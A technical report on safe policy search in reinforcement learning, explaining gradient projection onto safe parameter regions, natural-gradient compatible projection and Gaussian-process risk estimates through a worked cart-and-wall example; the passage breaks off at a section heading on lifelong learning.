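# Safe policy search in reinforcement learning: gradient projection and Gaussian-process risk models

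## Policy search, constraints and what "safe" can mean

Safe policy search is a branch of reinforcement learning that tries to improve a controller by trial and error without the trials doing damage. In reinforcement learning, a program acts on a system, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward later. Policy search directly adjusts the numbers that define the controller, usually by following a gradient of expected reward. A bad adjustment can break something when the controller runs a physical machine rather than a simulation. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product, which might damage itself or the plant, or injure people nearby.

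This report covers two ways to make policy search safer. The first is projection, which moves the controller back to the closest member of a set of acceptable controllers after each change. The second uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model learned from data, to estimate a controller's risk before anyone runs it. Most of the founding papers date from 2013 to 2020, and they don't all define "safe" the same way.

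### A cart on a rail

A machine simpler than a robot arm is enough to show the differences. A one-kilogram cart stands at rest on a frictionless rail, one metre short of a target. Twenty centimetres beyond the target is a wall, and hitting it damages the cart. The *state* is the cart's position x relative to the target together with its velocity v. The *action* is the force applied at each moment. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, here

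force = −θ₁x − θ₂v + noise,

where θ₁ acts like a spring pulling the cart to the target, θ₂ acts like a brake, and a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ lets the learner try slightly different forces. The two gains are the policy parameters, θ. Engineers know this rule as a proportional-derivative controller. A neural-network policy has thousands of parameters or more, but the description is otherwise the same.

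An episode is one run from start to finish. If the cart earns a reward rₜ at step t, the goal is to maximise the expected reward J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], where the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process.

The learner does not know the physics, so it cannot differentiate J directly. It can still estimate the gradient from episodes, through the identity

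∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · (R − b)],

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability density of the action taken in that state, R is the episode's total reward and b is a baseline such as the average reward. For the cart this is quite intuitive. If the noise happened to push the cart harder towards the target, and the episode went better than average, the estimate favours a larger θ₁. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the identity for any bounded function of the whole trajectory, so the same recipe also yields the gradient of a safety measure.

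The learner then takes a step, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), with step size α. The gradient describes J only near the current θ, so a long step can produce a much worse policy. In supervised learning, the next pass can correct such a mistake because the data stay fixed. Van Heeswijk (2022) points out in *Natural Policy Gradients In Reinforcement Learning Explained* that in reinforcement learning the next batch of data comes from the bad policy, so the learner may never recover.

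Real hardware adds a further problem, because someone has to run a bad policy to discover that it is bad. Without noise, gains of (4, 2) carry the cart 16 centimetres past the target, so it turns back 4 centimetres short of the wall. With the braking gain θ₂ cut from 2 to 0.4, the cart would go 73 centimetres past the target if nothing were in the way, so it hits the wall at speed. A reward for arriving quickly can easily push θ₂ down.

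### Three meanings of "safe"

**The parameters lie in a region known to be safe.** Suppose the cart's motor burns out above 10 newtons, and the cart never gets more than 1 metre from the target or faster than 2 metres per second. With non-negative gains, the force cannot exceed θ₁ + 2θ₂, so any such gains with θ₁ + 2θ₂ ≤ 10 are safe, and we can check this without running the cart. *Projected Natural Actor-Critic* (Thomas, Dabney and colleagues, 2013) used constraints of this sort for a simulated human arm moved by electrical stimulation of its muscles. The simulator did not model shoulder dislocation, so the paper limited the sizes of certain pairs of gains to limit the forces on the upper arm.

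**Expected cumulative cost stays below a limit h.** Each step now carries a cost C as well as a reward, for instance 1 for every step the cart spends against the wall, and the policy must satisfy

E[Σₜ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ h.

A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) use this setting in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, as do Achiam and colleagues. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) review seven common ways of writing a safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They attribute the popularity of the constrained Markov decision process to its form, in which cost adds up exactly as reward does, so existing methods still apply.

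**Every state in an episode is safe with at least a set probability.** Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, fix a set S of safe states and define the safety probability

Q(θ) = Pr(s₁ ∈ S, s₂ ∈ S, …, s_T ∈ S),

which must exceed a threshold. One bad step spoils the episode, and further bad steps make it no worse.

A policy can meet one of these standards and fail another. The gains (4, 0.4) are inside the motor's region, since 4 + 0.8 is well below 10, but they send the cart into the wall. A region accounts only for the risks considered in the analysis behind it, and this analysis was about the motor. The region can also be too strict. It excludes the gains (8, 4), which give a sum of 16, although on this task the force peaks at 8 newtons and the cart overshoots by only 4 centimetres.

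A policy can also meet a limit on expected cost but fail a requirement on the probability of safety, or the reverse. Suppose random bumps disturb the cart, each step against the wall adds one undiscounted unit of cost, the limit on expected cost is h = 0.3, and the required safety probability is 0.95. Policy A jams the cart against the wall for 50 steps in one episode out of a hundred. Its expected cost of 0.5 is too high, but 99% of its episodes are entirely safe. Policy B brushes the wall for a single step in one episode out of five, so its expected cost of 0.2 is acceptable but its safety probability of 0.8 is too low. B is much worse if a single touch ruins the cart, but A is much worse if the damage builds up with contact.

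Averaging over time can hide even more. A policy that touches the wall for exactly one step in every 100-step episode is safe 99% of the time, but its probability of completing an episode without touching the wall is zero. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) treats safety on average over time as necessary but not sufficient for a safe trajectory.

Wachi and colleagues use Boole's inequality to show that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted cost limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.95. The converse does not hold, so this limit can rule out policies that meet the safety probability. Policy A is safe in 99% of episodes but would need a limit ten times as high.

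Discounting weakens the link between cumulative cost and the probability of an accident, because late accidents count for less. Mestres and colleagues derive a bound showing that, for a horizon of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, a cost constraint designed to hold this probability to 5% guarantees only a limit of about 8.6%, unless the designer tightens it. They nonetheless trained their robots on a smoothed cumulative cost, because optimising the probability directly tended to stall learning. This is probably because an all-or-nothing signal gives the learner little information.

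Polymenakos (2020), in *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, gives two reasons not to simply subtract a penalty from the reward. Somebody has to weigh the penalty against the reward, and the learner may have to enter the dangerous states several times before the penalty has any effect. Mestres and colleagues found that a penalty can still work well. On a squatting task for a simulated humanoid robot, a penalised learner did about as well as their constrained one once the weight was right. But the right weight varied a great deal between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. With a constraint, the designer instead has to state a tolerable level of harm, which at least concerns the machine's behaviour.

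### Safe while learning, or only at the end

Any of these standards can apply to the final policy put into use or to every policy the learner tries on the way. The difference matters even when the best policy is perfectly safe. Thomas and colleagues searched for two gains to balance a simulated uBot-5, a mobile robot. The search ended inside the region they had marked as safe both with and without projection. With projection the robot never fell, but in a typical run without it, the robot fell four times before the search reached that region.

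Wachi and colleagues find that methods that limit cumulative cost are typically designed to be safe after convergence, while those that guarantee safety during training more often constrain each step separately. Achiam and colleagues also limit cumulative cost, but they aim for every policy update to nearly satisfy the limit. Because that limit applies to expected cost, a single episode can still exceed it.

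Safety during training matters more when a policy is trained on real hardware than in simulation. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid and drone policies in simulation and moved them to the hardware without further learning, so only the finished policies could damage a robot. Without a good simulator, training has to happen on the robot itself, and any trial could damage it.

### Projection onto a half-space

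The motor condition θ₁ + 2θ₂ ≤ 10 divides the plane of possible gains along a straight line. The set on one side of such a line, or of a flat boundary in more dimensions, is a half-space, written wᵀθ ≤ c. Here w = (1, 2) and c = 10. Projection replaces a point outside the set by the closest point inside it. For a half-space and ordinary straight-line distance there is an exact formula:

Π(θ) = θ − max(0, (wᵀθ − c)/(wᵀw)) · w.

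If θ already satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and θ does not change. Otherwise, the projection moves θ to the boundary along a line perpendicular to it.

Suppose a gradient step produces the gains (8, 4). Then wᵀθ = 16, which exceeds the limit of 10 by 6. Since wᵀw = 5, the projection subtracts 6/5 = 1.2 times (1, 2). The projected gains are (6.8, 1.6), which meet the limit exactly because 6.8 + 3.2 = 10.

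These new gains protect the motor, but they also carry the cart 36 centimetres past the target and into the wall. The unprojected gains would have missed the wall. The projection mostly reduced the braking gain, because that was the shortest way back to the constraint line. The formula worked correctly, but it enforces only the constraint it is given.

When the true constraint is curved, Yang and colleagues replace the cost limit with its linear approximation around the current policy, so the feasible set becomes a half-space for one small step. Their update includes the formula above as a special case.

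### Measuring a step by its effect on behaviour

"Closest" assumed that the distance between parameters is the distance that matters. This is doubtful, partly because that distance depends on units. If the cart's position is measured in centimetres instead of metres, θ₁ for the same spring is 100 times smaller, and the slope of J with respect to θ₁ is 100 times larger. With the same step size, a plain gradient step then changes the spring's actual stiffness by 10,000 times as much. Kakade (2001) made the general point in *A Natural Policy Gradient* that the plain update adds quantities whose units do not match.

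A better measure compares what the policies do. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q. It is the average of log(p/q) under p. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but it is not a true distance because swapping p and q can change its value. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, it equals (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²).

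Van Heeswijk compares two such pairs. In both, the means are 0 and 1, so the parameters are equally far apart. With σ = 0.3 the distributions hardly overlap, and with σ = 3 they are almost the same. The formula gives divergences of about 5.56 and 0.056, a factor of one hundred. (The lecture note prints 0.82 and 0.023, which are mistaken.)

For small changes Δ in the parameters, the divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where

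F = E[∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ]

is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly a small change in each parameter, or in a combination of them, alters the policy's action probabilities. For the cart, F is the average of the products of position and velocity, divided by σ². A gain matters more if the quantity it multiplies is usually large, and less if noise drowns its effect.

The natural gradient is F⁻¹∇J(θ), the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of this matrix. It takes long steps in directions where behaviour barely changes and short ones where behaviour is sensitive, and the change from metres to centimetres no longer affects how the policy changes. In Kakade's test on a noisy one-dimensional control problem, the natural gradient reached a given level of performance about a thousand times faster than the ordinary gradient.

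Many later methods, including that of Achiam and colleagues, also cap the KL divergence between successive policies and call the permitted neighbourhood a trust region. The cap limits unexpected changes in behaviour, but it is not a safety constraint, because even a small change could make a cart that turns back 4 centimetres from a wall hit it. The Fisher matrix can also define "closest" in the projection, and Thomas and colleagues argue that it should when the method uses natural gradients.

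### Predicting with a Gaussian process

Projection needs a feasible set. If the set isn't known in advance, the learner has to infer from data which policies are safe, and with few trials it also has to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Once conditioned on data, it gives a mean prediction and an uncertainty at every input. For the cart, the input could be the current state and force, and the output could be the change in state one step later.

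The designer supplies a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, in its unit form k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which expects smooth functions. Given observed outputs y with noise variance σₙ², the prediction at a new input x has

mean m(x) = kₓᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y,

variance s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹kₓ.

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, kₓ contains those between the observed inputs and x, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how close the observed inputs are to x.

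For a single observation y = 1 at x = 0, with the unit kernel and noise variance 0.01, K + σₙ²I is the scalar 1.01. At x = 1 the kernel value is exp(−½) ≈ 0.607, so the mean is 0.607/1.01 ≈ 0.60 and the variance is 1 − 0.368/1.01 ≈ 0.64, a standard deviation of 0.80. At x = 3 the kernel value is only 0.011, so the mean drops to about 0.01 and the standard deviation returns to 1.0, its value before any data.

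The variance formula printed by Polymenakos and colleagues is missing the matrix inverse. This is evidently a misprint, since the formula would give a negative variance at x = 0 in this example. Polymenakos uses the standard form in the later thesis.

In the same example, suppose any output above 1.5 is dangerous. The model's predictions then imply a risk of about 13% at x = 1 and 7% at x = 3. The input x = 3 looks safer, even though the data contain almost no information about it, because predictions far from the data rely on the model's initial assumption that outputs average zero. If that assumption is a poor one for the system, the 7% estimate is unreliable.

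Predicting a whole episode requires a chain of such predictions, each starting from the uncertain result of the last. Polymenakos and colleagues keep the computation manageable with moment matching, which replaces each non-Gaussian prediction with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

### Four approaches and where they part

Thomas and colleagues assume a known safe region of parameters and project every update onto it. A related approach applies projection across a long series of tasks and bounds the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed feasible choice in hindsight. Yang and colleagues do not assume a known region, so they estimate the expected cost from experience and project onto the set of policies that keep it within the limit h. Polymenakos and colleagues learn a Gaussian-process model of the system and run only policies whose estimated probability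 of being safe is high enough. A closely related method fits a Gaussian process to the safety of the policies themselves instead of to the system.

Their proponents disagree on three points. The first is whether projection distorts what is learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) states that it is unclear whether combining a policy gradient with projection yields an optimal policy, and derives a correction to the gradient. The second is whether a Gaussian process's risk estimate can be trusted, since Polymenakos relies on the model's own variance and does not try to bound the difference between the model and the real system. The third is scale. A controller with two gains for a balancing robot has far fewer parameters than a neural network that controls a humanoid, and in the humanoid experiments of Mestres and colleagues, some of the conditions behind their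 safety theorem did not hold.

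## Keeping the parameters inside a region known to be safe

For many controllers, engineers know which settings are safe before any learning starts. Thomas and colleagues give the example of proportional-integral-derivative controllers, the most widely used kind in industry, which add a term for accumulated error to the cart's spring and brake. Given a model of the system, established techniques can compute the set of gains that keep it stable. A learner can then search that set for the best gains. If it projects every update back into the set, every policy it tries will be in the set too.

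The gains are guaranteed to lie in the region from the first update, even if the gradient estimate is noisy, the step size is far too long and the reward is badly designed. But the region has to be correct, and it has to allow for exploration noise. The cart's motor limit, θ₁ + 2θ₂ ≤ 10, bounds only the force that the two gains can produce, and the noise adds to that force.

### From Rosen's method to reinforcement learning

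J. B. Rosen published the gradient projection method in 1960, for optimisation problems in general. Rosen projected the direction of the step. When the search reaches a boundary, the method removes the part of the gradient that points through it, and the search slides along the boundary. If the columns of a matrix N hold the gradients of the constraints that currently bind, the new direction is Pg, with

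P = I − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀ.

At the cart's motor limit, projection changes a gradient of (3, 1) to (2, −1). The spring gain θ₁ then rises and the braking gain θ₂ falls at rates that keep θ₁ + 2θ₂ constant.

Goldstein in 1964, and Levitin and Polyak a year later, took the whole step and then projected its end point, as the half-space formula does. Bertsekas (1976), in *On the Goldstein-Levitin-Polyak Gradient Projection Method*, explains that Rosen's method is slow when many constraints bind at the solution because it stops each time it meets a new one, whereas a projected point can land on many boundaries at once. However, the projection has to be easy to compute. Upper and lower bounds on each variable only require clipping, but a general region with flat sides requires solving a quadratic program at every step. Rosen's method also lacked a rigorous proof of convergence for decades. *Discussion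 on the convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1987) gave one for three dimensions, and *Global convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1989) gave one for the general case.

Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya combined Rosen's projection with policy gradients in 2007. In their 2009 chapter, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, the learner maximises one average reward while keeping several others above thresholds, and a "restoration move" pulls the parameters back after a violation. On a decision problem with three states and nine policy parameters, the learner met all the constraints early in training, while one that added the rewards together never met one of them.

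Uchibe and Doya, however, estimated the feasible set from the rewards rather than knowing it in advance, so the learner had to find its boundary by experience. In their second test, a simulated two-link arm had to avoid one of four objects. It touched that object early in training and learned to avoid it after about 1,000 episodes. Their method is a forerunner of those that estimate a cost limit from data.

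An actor–critic algorithm adjusts a policy, the actor, using a second learned function, the critic, which predicts future reward. In *Natural actor–critic algorithms*, Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009) projected each update onto a bounded set because their convergence proofs required the policy parameters to stay bounded. The projection was unrelated to safety, and they left it out of their experiments because the parameters stayed bounded without it.

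Three of the four algorithms by Bhatnagar and colleagues used natural gradients, so by 2009 both parts of a safe natural-gradient method, the natural gradient and the projection, had been published. Thomas and colleagues point out that Bhatnagar and colleagues did not give a principled way to choose the projection. This choice can determine which policy the learner ends up with.

### Natural gradient descent as mirror descent

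In 2013, Thomas and colleagues introduced Projected Natural Actor-Critic, which keeps the policy parameters inside a region known to be safe. They started from mirror descent, an optimisation method that already had a standard way of handling constraints, and showed that natural gradient descent is a special case of it. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Liu and colleagues, 2014) restated the algorithm as part of a wider theory of reinforcement learning.

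Mirror descent deals with the mismatch of units described earlier. Instead of adding a gradient directly to the parameters, it converts the parameters into gradient-like quantities, makes the update there, and converts the result back. To minimise a function f, the update is

xₖ₊₁ = ∇ψ\*(∇ψ(xₖ) − α∇f(xₖ)),

where ψ is a strongly convex function that the designer chooses, and ψ\*(y) = maxₓ{xᵀy − ψ(x)} is its conjugate.

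Theorem 5.1 in the paper takes ψ(x) = ½xᵀGx, where G is the matrix that measures distance, for instance the Fisher matrix at the current policy. The proof is short:

1. The gradient of ψ is Gx, so the outward conversion multiplies by G.
2. The expression xᵀy − ½xᵀGx is largest at x = G⁻¹y. This gives ψ\*(y) = ½yᵀG⁻¹y, whose gradient is G⁻¹y, so the return conversion multiplies by G⁻¹.
3. The update is therefore G⁻¹(Gxₖ − α∇f(xₖ)) = xₖ − αG⁻¹∇f(xₖ), which is exactly a natural gradient step.

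Now suppose x must stay in a closed convex set X. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) Mirror descent handles this by adding to ψ a function that is zero inside X and infinite outside. The maximum that defines ψ\* then runs only over points of X. Maximising xᵀy − ½xᵀGx over X gives the same point as minimising ½(z − x)ᵀG(z − x), with z = G⁻¹y, because the two expressions differ only in sign and by a constant. So the return conversion now includes a projection, and the distance in that projection is the one that G defines:

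xₖ₊₁ = Πᴳ(xₖ − αG⁻¹∇f(xₖ)), where Πᴳ(z) is the x in X that minimises ½(z − x)ᵀG(z − x).

### The algorithm

For policy search the signs change, because the learner maximises reward. Let Θ be the region of safe parameters, F the Fisher matrix at θₖ and ĝₖ an estimate of the natural gradient F⁻¹∇J(θₖ). The learner runs the current policy, updates its estimates of ĝₖ and F, and sets

θₖ₊₁ = Πᶠ(θₖ + αĝₖ),

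with the projection now onto Θ. Not every natural actor–critic computes F, so the paper gives a running estimate. It starts from a multiple of the identity matrix, and after each action the learner mixes in a little of the product ∇log π(a|s)∇log π(a|s)ᵀ. Many existing algorithms follow biased estimates of the natural gradient. Thomas and colleagues used an unbiased one, because their argument for the projection applies only to the true natural gradient.

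If the safe region has flat sides, we can write it as Wθ ≤ c, with one row of W for each constraint. Projecting a point y is then a quadratic program:

minimise ½θᵀFθ − yᵀFθ, subject to Wθ ≤ c.

When only one constraint wᵀθ ≤ c applies, there is again an exact formula:

Πᶠ(y) = y − max(0, (wᵀy − c)/(wᵀF⁻¹w)) · F⁻¹w.

With F equal to the identity, this is the formula for ordinary distance.

For the cart, the two projections give quite different controllers. Suppose the current gains are (4, 2) and a step takes them to (8, 4), which breaks the motor limit. If we ignore noise and discounting, F is proportional to the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) over an episode in which the cart comes to rest. Then F⁻¹w is proportional to (8, 6), and the projected gains are (5.6, 2.2), compared with (6.8, 1.6) for the Euclidean projection. F weights a change in the braking gain more heavily than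 an equal change in the spring gain, so this projection reduces the braking gain less.

Without noise, the cart now goes 19 centimetres past the target and just misses the wall, which it hit after the Euclidean projection. This is partly luck, since the calculation doesn't take the wall into account. But a projection that changes behaviour as little as possible is more likely to preserve whatever was good about the step.

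### Why the projection must match the gradient

The search should stop at a constrained optimum. A step from there will usually leave the region, because the unconstrained optimum is outside it, and the projection should then return the parameters to the constrained optimum, making it a *fixed point* of the update.

With the ordinary gradient and Euclidean projection, x is a fixed point exactly when −∇f(x) points straight out of the set at x, perpendicular to the boundary or, at a corner, between the perpendiculars of the sides that meet there. Lemma 7.1 states that the natural gradient with its matching projection has the same fixed points. The step multiplies the gradient by G⁻¹ and the projection measures distance with G, so the two cancel and the condition on −∇f(x) does not change. Thomas and colleagues call such a projection compatible. If a Euclidean projection follows a natural gradient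 step, G⁻¹ does not cancel, and the search stops where −G⁻¹∇f(x) points straight out of the set, which may be at a different point.

The paper illustrates this with a small problem: minimise f(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx, with A = diag(1, 0.01) and b = (−0.2, −0.1), subject to x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Written out,

f(x) = x₁² + 0.01x₂² − 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂, with gradient (2x₁ − 0.2, 0.02x₂ − 0.1).

Without constraints, the minimum is at (0.1, 5), far outside the triangle. The constrained minimum lies on the sloping edge x₁ + x₂ = 1. The gradient there must be perpendicular to the edge, so its two components are equal. Setting 2x₁ − 0.2 = 0.02(1 − x₁) − 0.1 gives 2.02x₁ = 0.12, so the optimum is about (0.059, 0.941). At this point, both components of the gradient are −0.081 and f is about −0.0936.

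The natural methods in the example use G = A. The paper calls A the Hessian of f, which is actually 2A, but the difference only rescales the step. A natural step adds 2α(0.1 − x₁, 5 − x₂), which points directly at the unconstrained minimum. With α = 0.01, a step from the constrained optimum ends at about (0.060, 1.022), where the sum of the coordinates is too large by 0.082.

The compatible projection moves the point back along A⁻¹(1, 1) = (1, 100). The step had added a hundred times as much to x₂ as to x₁, and the projection subtracts in the same ratio, so the point returns exactly to the optimum. The Euclidean projection instead subtracts 0.041 from each coordinate and ends at (0.019, 0.981). Another step followed by a Euclidean projection ends at the corner (0, 1).

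From any point on the sloping edge, a small natural step followed by Euclidean projection changes x₁ by −α(3.9 + 2x₁). This change is always negative, so the search drifts along the edge until x₁ reaches zero at the corner (0, 1). It stays there because the next step leads to (0.002, 1.08), and the closest point of the triangle is again (0, 1). At this corner f is −0.0900, which is worse than at the optimum. If the feasible set were only the segment between (0, 1) and the optimum, the search would settle at the worst point in it.

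Bertsekas (1982) described a similar problem in *Projected Newton Methods for Optimization Problems with Simple Constraints*. If a matrix rescales the gradient and an ordinary projection follows, there may be no step size that reduces f. He avoided this by restricting the matrix to be diagonal in the coordinates where a bound is binding. If the whole matrix is diagonal and the constraints are simple bounds, the compatible and Euclidean projections are the same, since both clip each coordinate. They differ when a constraint involves several parameters, as the motor limit does, or when the matrix links them.

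The final algorithm in the paper by Thomas and colleagues is simple, and a reviewer thought it seemed trivial because only the distance in the projection was new. The example shows that this change can nonetheless determine the result. The mismatched projection is just as safe, since (0, 1) satisfies every constraint, but it performs worse.

The lemma identifies where the search can stop but doesn't guarantee that it will get there. Proving convergence requires more structure. *Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020) proves convergence for linear systems with quadratic costs, using the ordinary gradient. The proof assumes that the set of allowed gains is closed, convex, and contains the optimal gains, and that the projection is exact.

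### A stimulated arm and a balancing robot

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on functional electrical stimulation, which moves a paralysed person's arm by stimulating its muscles through implanted probes. In this problem, the safest policies did not score best. Arms differ in length, mass, spasticity and fatigue, and a controller tuned on a simulated ideal arm had needed manual adjustment for a person with biceps spasticity. A learning algorithm could adapt to each person, provided it did not dislocate the person's shoulder in the process.

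The simulated arm had two joints and six muscles. In each two-second episode, the controller had to move the arm from a random starting position to a random target. The reward penalised errors in the joint angles and high stimulation. The researchers compared an unconstrained natural actor–critic with two projected versions, one with the compatible projection and one with the Euclidean projection. They ran each algorithm ten times for a million episodes, far more than it needed to converge, and averaged the returns over the last 250,000.

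The unconstrained learner scored highest, but its final policy lay in the dangerous region. It reached the target quickly and with little total muscle force, but it caused short, large spikes in the forces around the shoulder. Both projection methods stayed within the limits, and compatible projection scored higher than Euclidean projection. The authors suspect that compatible projection came close to the best policy in the safe region, but they did not establish this.

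The ranking matches the theory, but it comes from one task, and the evidence on safety is indirect because the simulator could not show whether a shoulder would dislocate. A million two-second movements would take 23 days without a pause, so nobody could repeat the comparison on a patient. Earlier work had adapted such controllers with a few hundred movements.

The second study used the balancing uBot-5 described earlier. Here, projection only had to keep the learner inside the safe region on its way to the best gains. Each of 20 trials had 100 episodes of 20 seconds, in a crude simulation with random upper-body movements. A fall ended the episode with a large penalty. These penalties quickly drove the unconstrained learner back to safe gains, but the robot had to fall before each one.

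### Who can supply the region?

Projection requires a known convex set of safe parameters. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that such a set would be easy to describe for more complex systems, and wondered whether the method applied outside medicine. This is the main objection to the approach, and the answer depends mostly on how much engineers know about the machine and whether the policy's parameters have a physical meaning.

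The approach best suits machines that engineers can model and control with a few gains. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), a learner flies a simulated quadcopter by switching among gains from a set designed to keep it safe. Average total reward fell as policies chose more often at random, from about −1,914 when one choice in ten was random to −2,353 when all were. The largest pitch angle stayed about the same, so the safety came almost entirely from the set of gains rather than from the learner's choices among them.

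An accurate model is not always necessary. Thomas and colleagues did not have one for an individual patient's arm, but they could still specify conservative limits on the gains.

Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, note that the set of stabilising controllers is generally not convex, even for linear systems with linear controllers. Suppose the cart's controller sets the rate at which the force changes, with gains a on acceleration, b on velocity and c on position. The system is stable when all three gains are positive and ab > c. The gains (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0.9) and (3, 3, 8.9) are both stable, but at their midpoint, (2, 2, 4.9), the cart swings back and forth ever more widely.

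Gu and colleagues therefore compute a smaller convex set inside the true one and project each policy-gradient step onto it. Their controllers are recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of past observations, and the tests included steering a vehicle and regulating the frequency of a power grid. The method needed fewer samples than a policy gradient without projection and ended with higher reward. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) applies the same idea to another class of networks, and for linear systems every controller it uses in training is stable. So the approach can be used with neural networks, but the designer needs a full or partial model of the system.

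Without such a model, the weights of a neural network are a poor place to state a safety rule, because no engineer can say which values are dangerous. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, have a computer find the region instead. Their learner already has a safe policy for one task and must adapt to another without becoming unsafe on the first. (Lifelong learners with regret bounds also face a series of tasks, but start without such a certificate.) The method has three stages:

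1. A labelling rule marks which actions are unsafe in each state, for example moving towards an adjacent hole in the ice.
2. Starting from the safe policy's weights, the program looks for the largest box of weights in which it can prove that the network always prefers a safe action. It does this by passing intervals through the network in place of single numbers. In a state with k safe actions, it is enough that their probabilities add up to more than k/(k + 1), since at least one of them must then be likelier than any unsafe action.
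3. The learner trains on the new task and clips its weights back into the box after every update.

On a four-by-four grid of ice with holes, all the methods compared learned the new task perfectly. Back on the original task, 10% of episodes were safe after unconstrained training, 60% after training with a penalty on changes to important weights, and 100% after training with projection. The projection approach certifies the network itself, unlike methods that correct each action as the policy runs.

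The certificate requires a finite number of states and actions, someone who can label the unsafe ones, and a policy that always takes its most probable action. It covers only the original task, so the learner can still do damage while practising the new one.

For many machines, none of this knowledge is available. Examples include the robot arm learning to assemble a new product and any machine whose contacts with its surroundings nobody has modelled. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out that when a learner has no model, both the dynamics and the long-term boundary of safety are unknown. A state can meet every constraint now and still lead to a violation later. For example, a cart four centimetres from the wall may be moving too fast to stop before hitting it.

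Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, need only a cautious backup controller that is already safe. They add a neural network whose output is zero at first, so the combined policy starts out identical to the backup. The program then tests recent weight changes in trial runs, estimates how quickly safety deteriorates in each direction, and projects the next update onto a small region that should be safe. It tests the projected update before accepting it, and shrinks the region if the test fails. The size of the projection problem depends on the number of stored changes and safety constraints, not on the number of weights.

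In one of their two experiments, a system like the frictionless cart learned by imitating a malicious expert, and the method rejected the unsafe updates. Their proof that every policy stays safe relies on a bound, estimated from samples, on how sharply safety can change with the weights. The algorithm also uses trial runs to measure the safety of each update before projecting it. These runs can include unsafe policies, so they have to take place in a simulator or somewhere else where a failure does no harm.

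## Projection across many tasks, with a bound on regret

Projected Natural Actor-Critic learns one task on one machine. A workshop might have ten carts with different masses and motors, and learning each controller from scratch would make no use of what the carts have in common. *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) extends projection to a learner that faces many tasks in turn and may face any earlier task again. Someone still has to supply a region of safe parameters for each task.

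They also proved a bound on the learner's regret, its extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. This bound applies to performance, not to safety, which depends on the projection.

### Sharing knowledge between tasks

Suppose the policy for task t has d parameters, collected in a vector αₜ. Bou Ammar and colleagues assume that

αₜ = L sₜ,

where L is a matrix with d rows and k columns that all tasks share, and sₜ is a list of k coefficients for task t alone. Each column of L is a reusable pattern of gains, and sₜ sets how much of each pattern the task needs. Once L is good, a new task only has to learn k numbers, and data from any task can improve L.

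Sharing also means that practising on one task can make the policy for another unsafe. For example, a light cart might have the motor limit θ₁ + 2θ₂ ≤ 10, while a heavy cart with a stronger motor has a limit of 24. If L is the single column (2, 1), with coefficient 2 for the light cart and 4 for the heavy one, their gains are (4, 2) and (8, 4). The values of θ₁ + 2θ₂ are 8 and 16, so both carts are safe. The learner then practises only on the heavy cart and changes L to (2.5, 1.5). The heavy cart's gains become (10, 6), and its new value of 22 is still within the limit. But the light cart's gains become (5, 3), and its new value of 11 could burn out the motor.

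Bou Ammar and others had published a lifelong policy-gradient learner, PG-ELLA, in 2014, which optimised the shared knowledge without constraints. The 2015 paper blames this for unsafe policies. Its remedy is to give every task linear constraints, Aₜαₜ ≤ bₜ, and to enforce the constraints of all tasks seen so far whenever L changes. After r rounds, the learner should

minimise Σⱼ η ℓⱼ(L sₜ₍ⱼ₎) + μ₁‖S‖² + μ₂‖L‖²,

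subject to Aₜ L sₜ ≤ bₜ for every task seen so far, and p ≤ eigenvalues of LLᵀ ≤ q.

Here ℓⱼ is the loss in round j, t(j) is the task met in that round, S collects all the coefficient vectors, η weights the losses, and the last two terms discourage large numbers. The upper bound q stops the shared patterns from growing without limit. The lower bound p stops them from shrinking towards zero, which would require enormous coefficients. (If there are fewer patterns than parameters, LLᵀ always has a zero eigenvalue and no positive p is possible. The bounds make sense for LᵀL, which the paper uses later.)

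### One round of the algorithm

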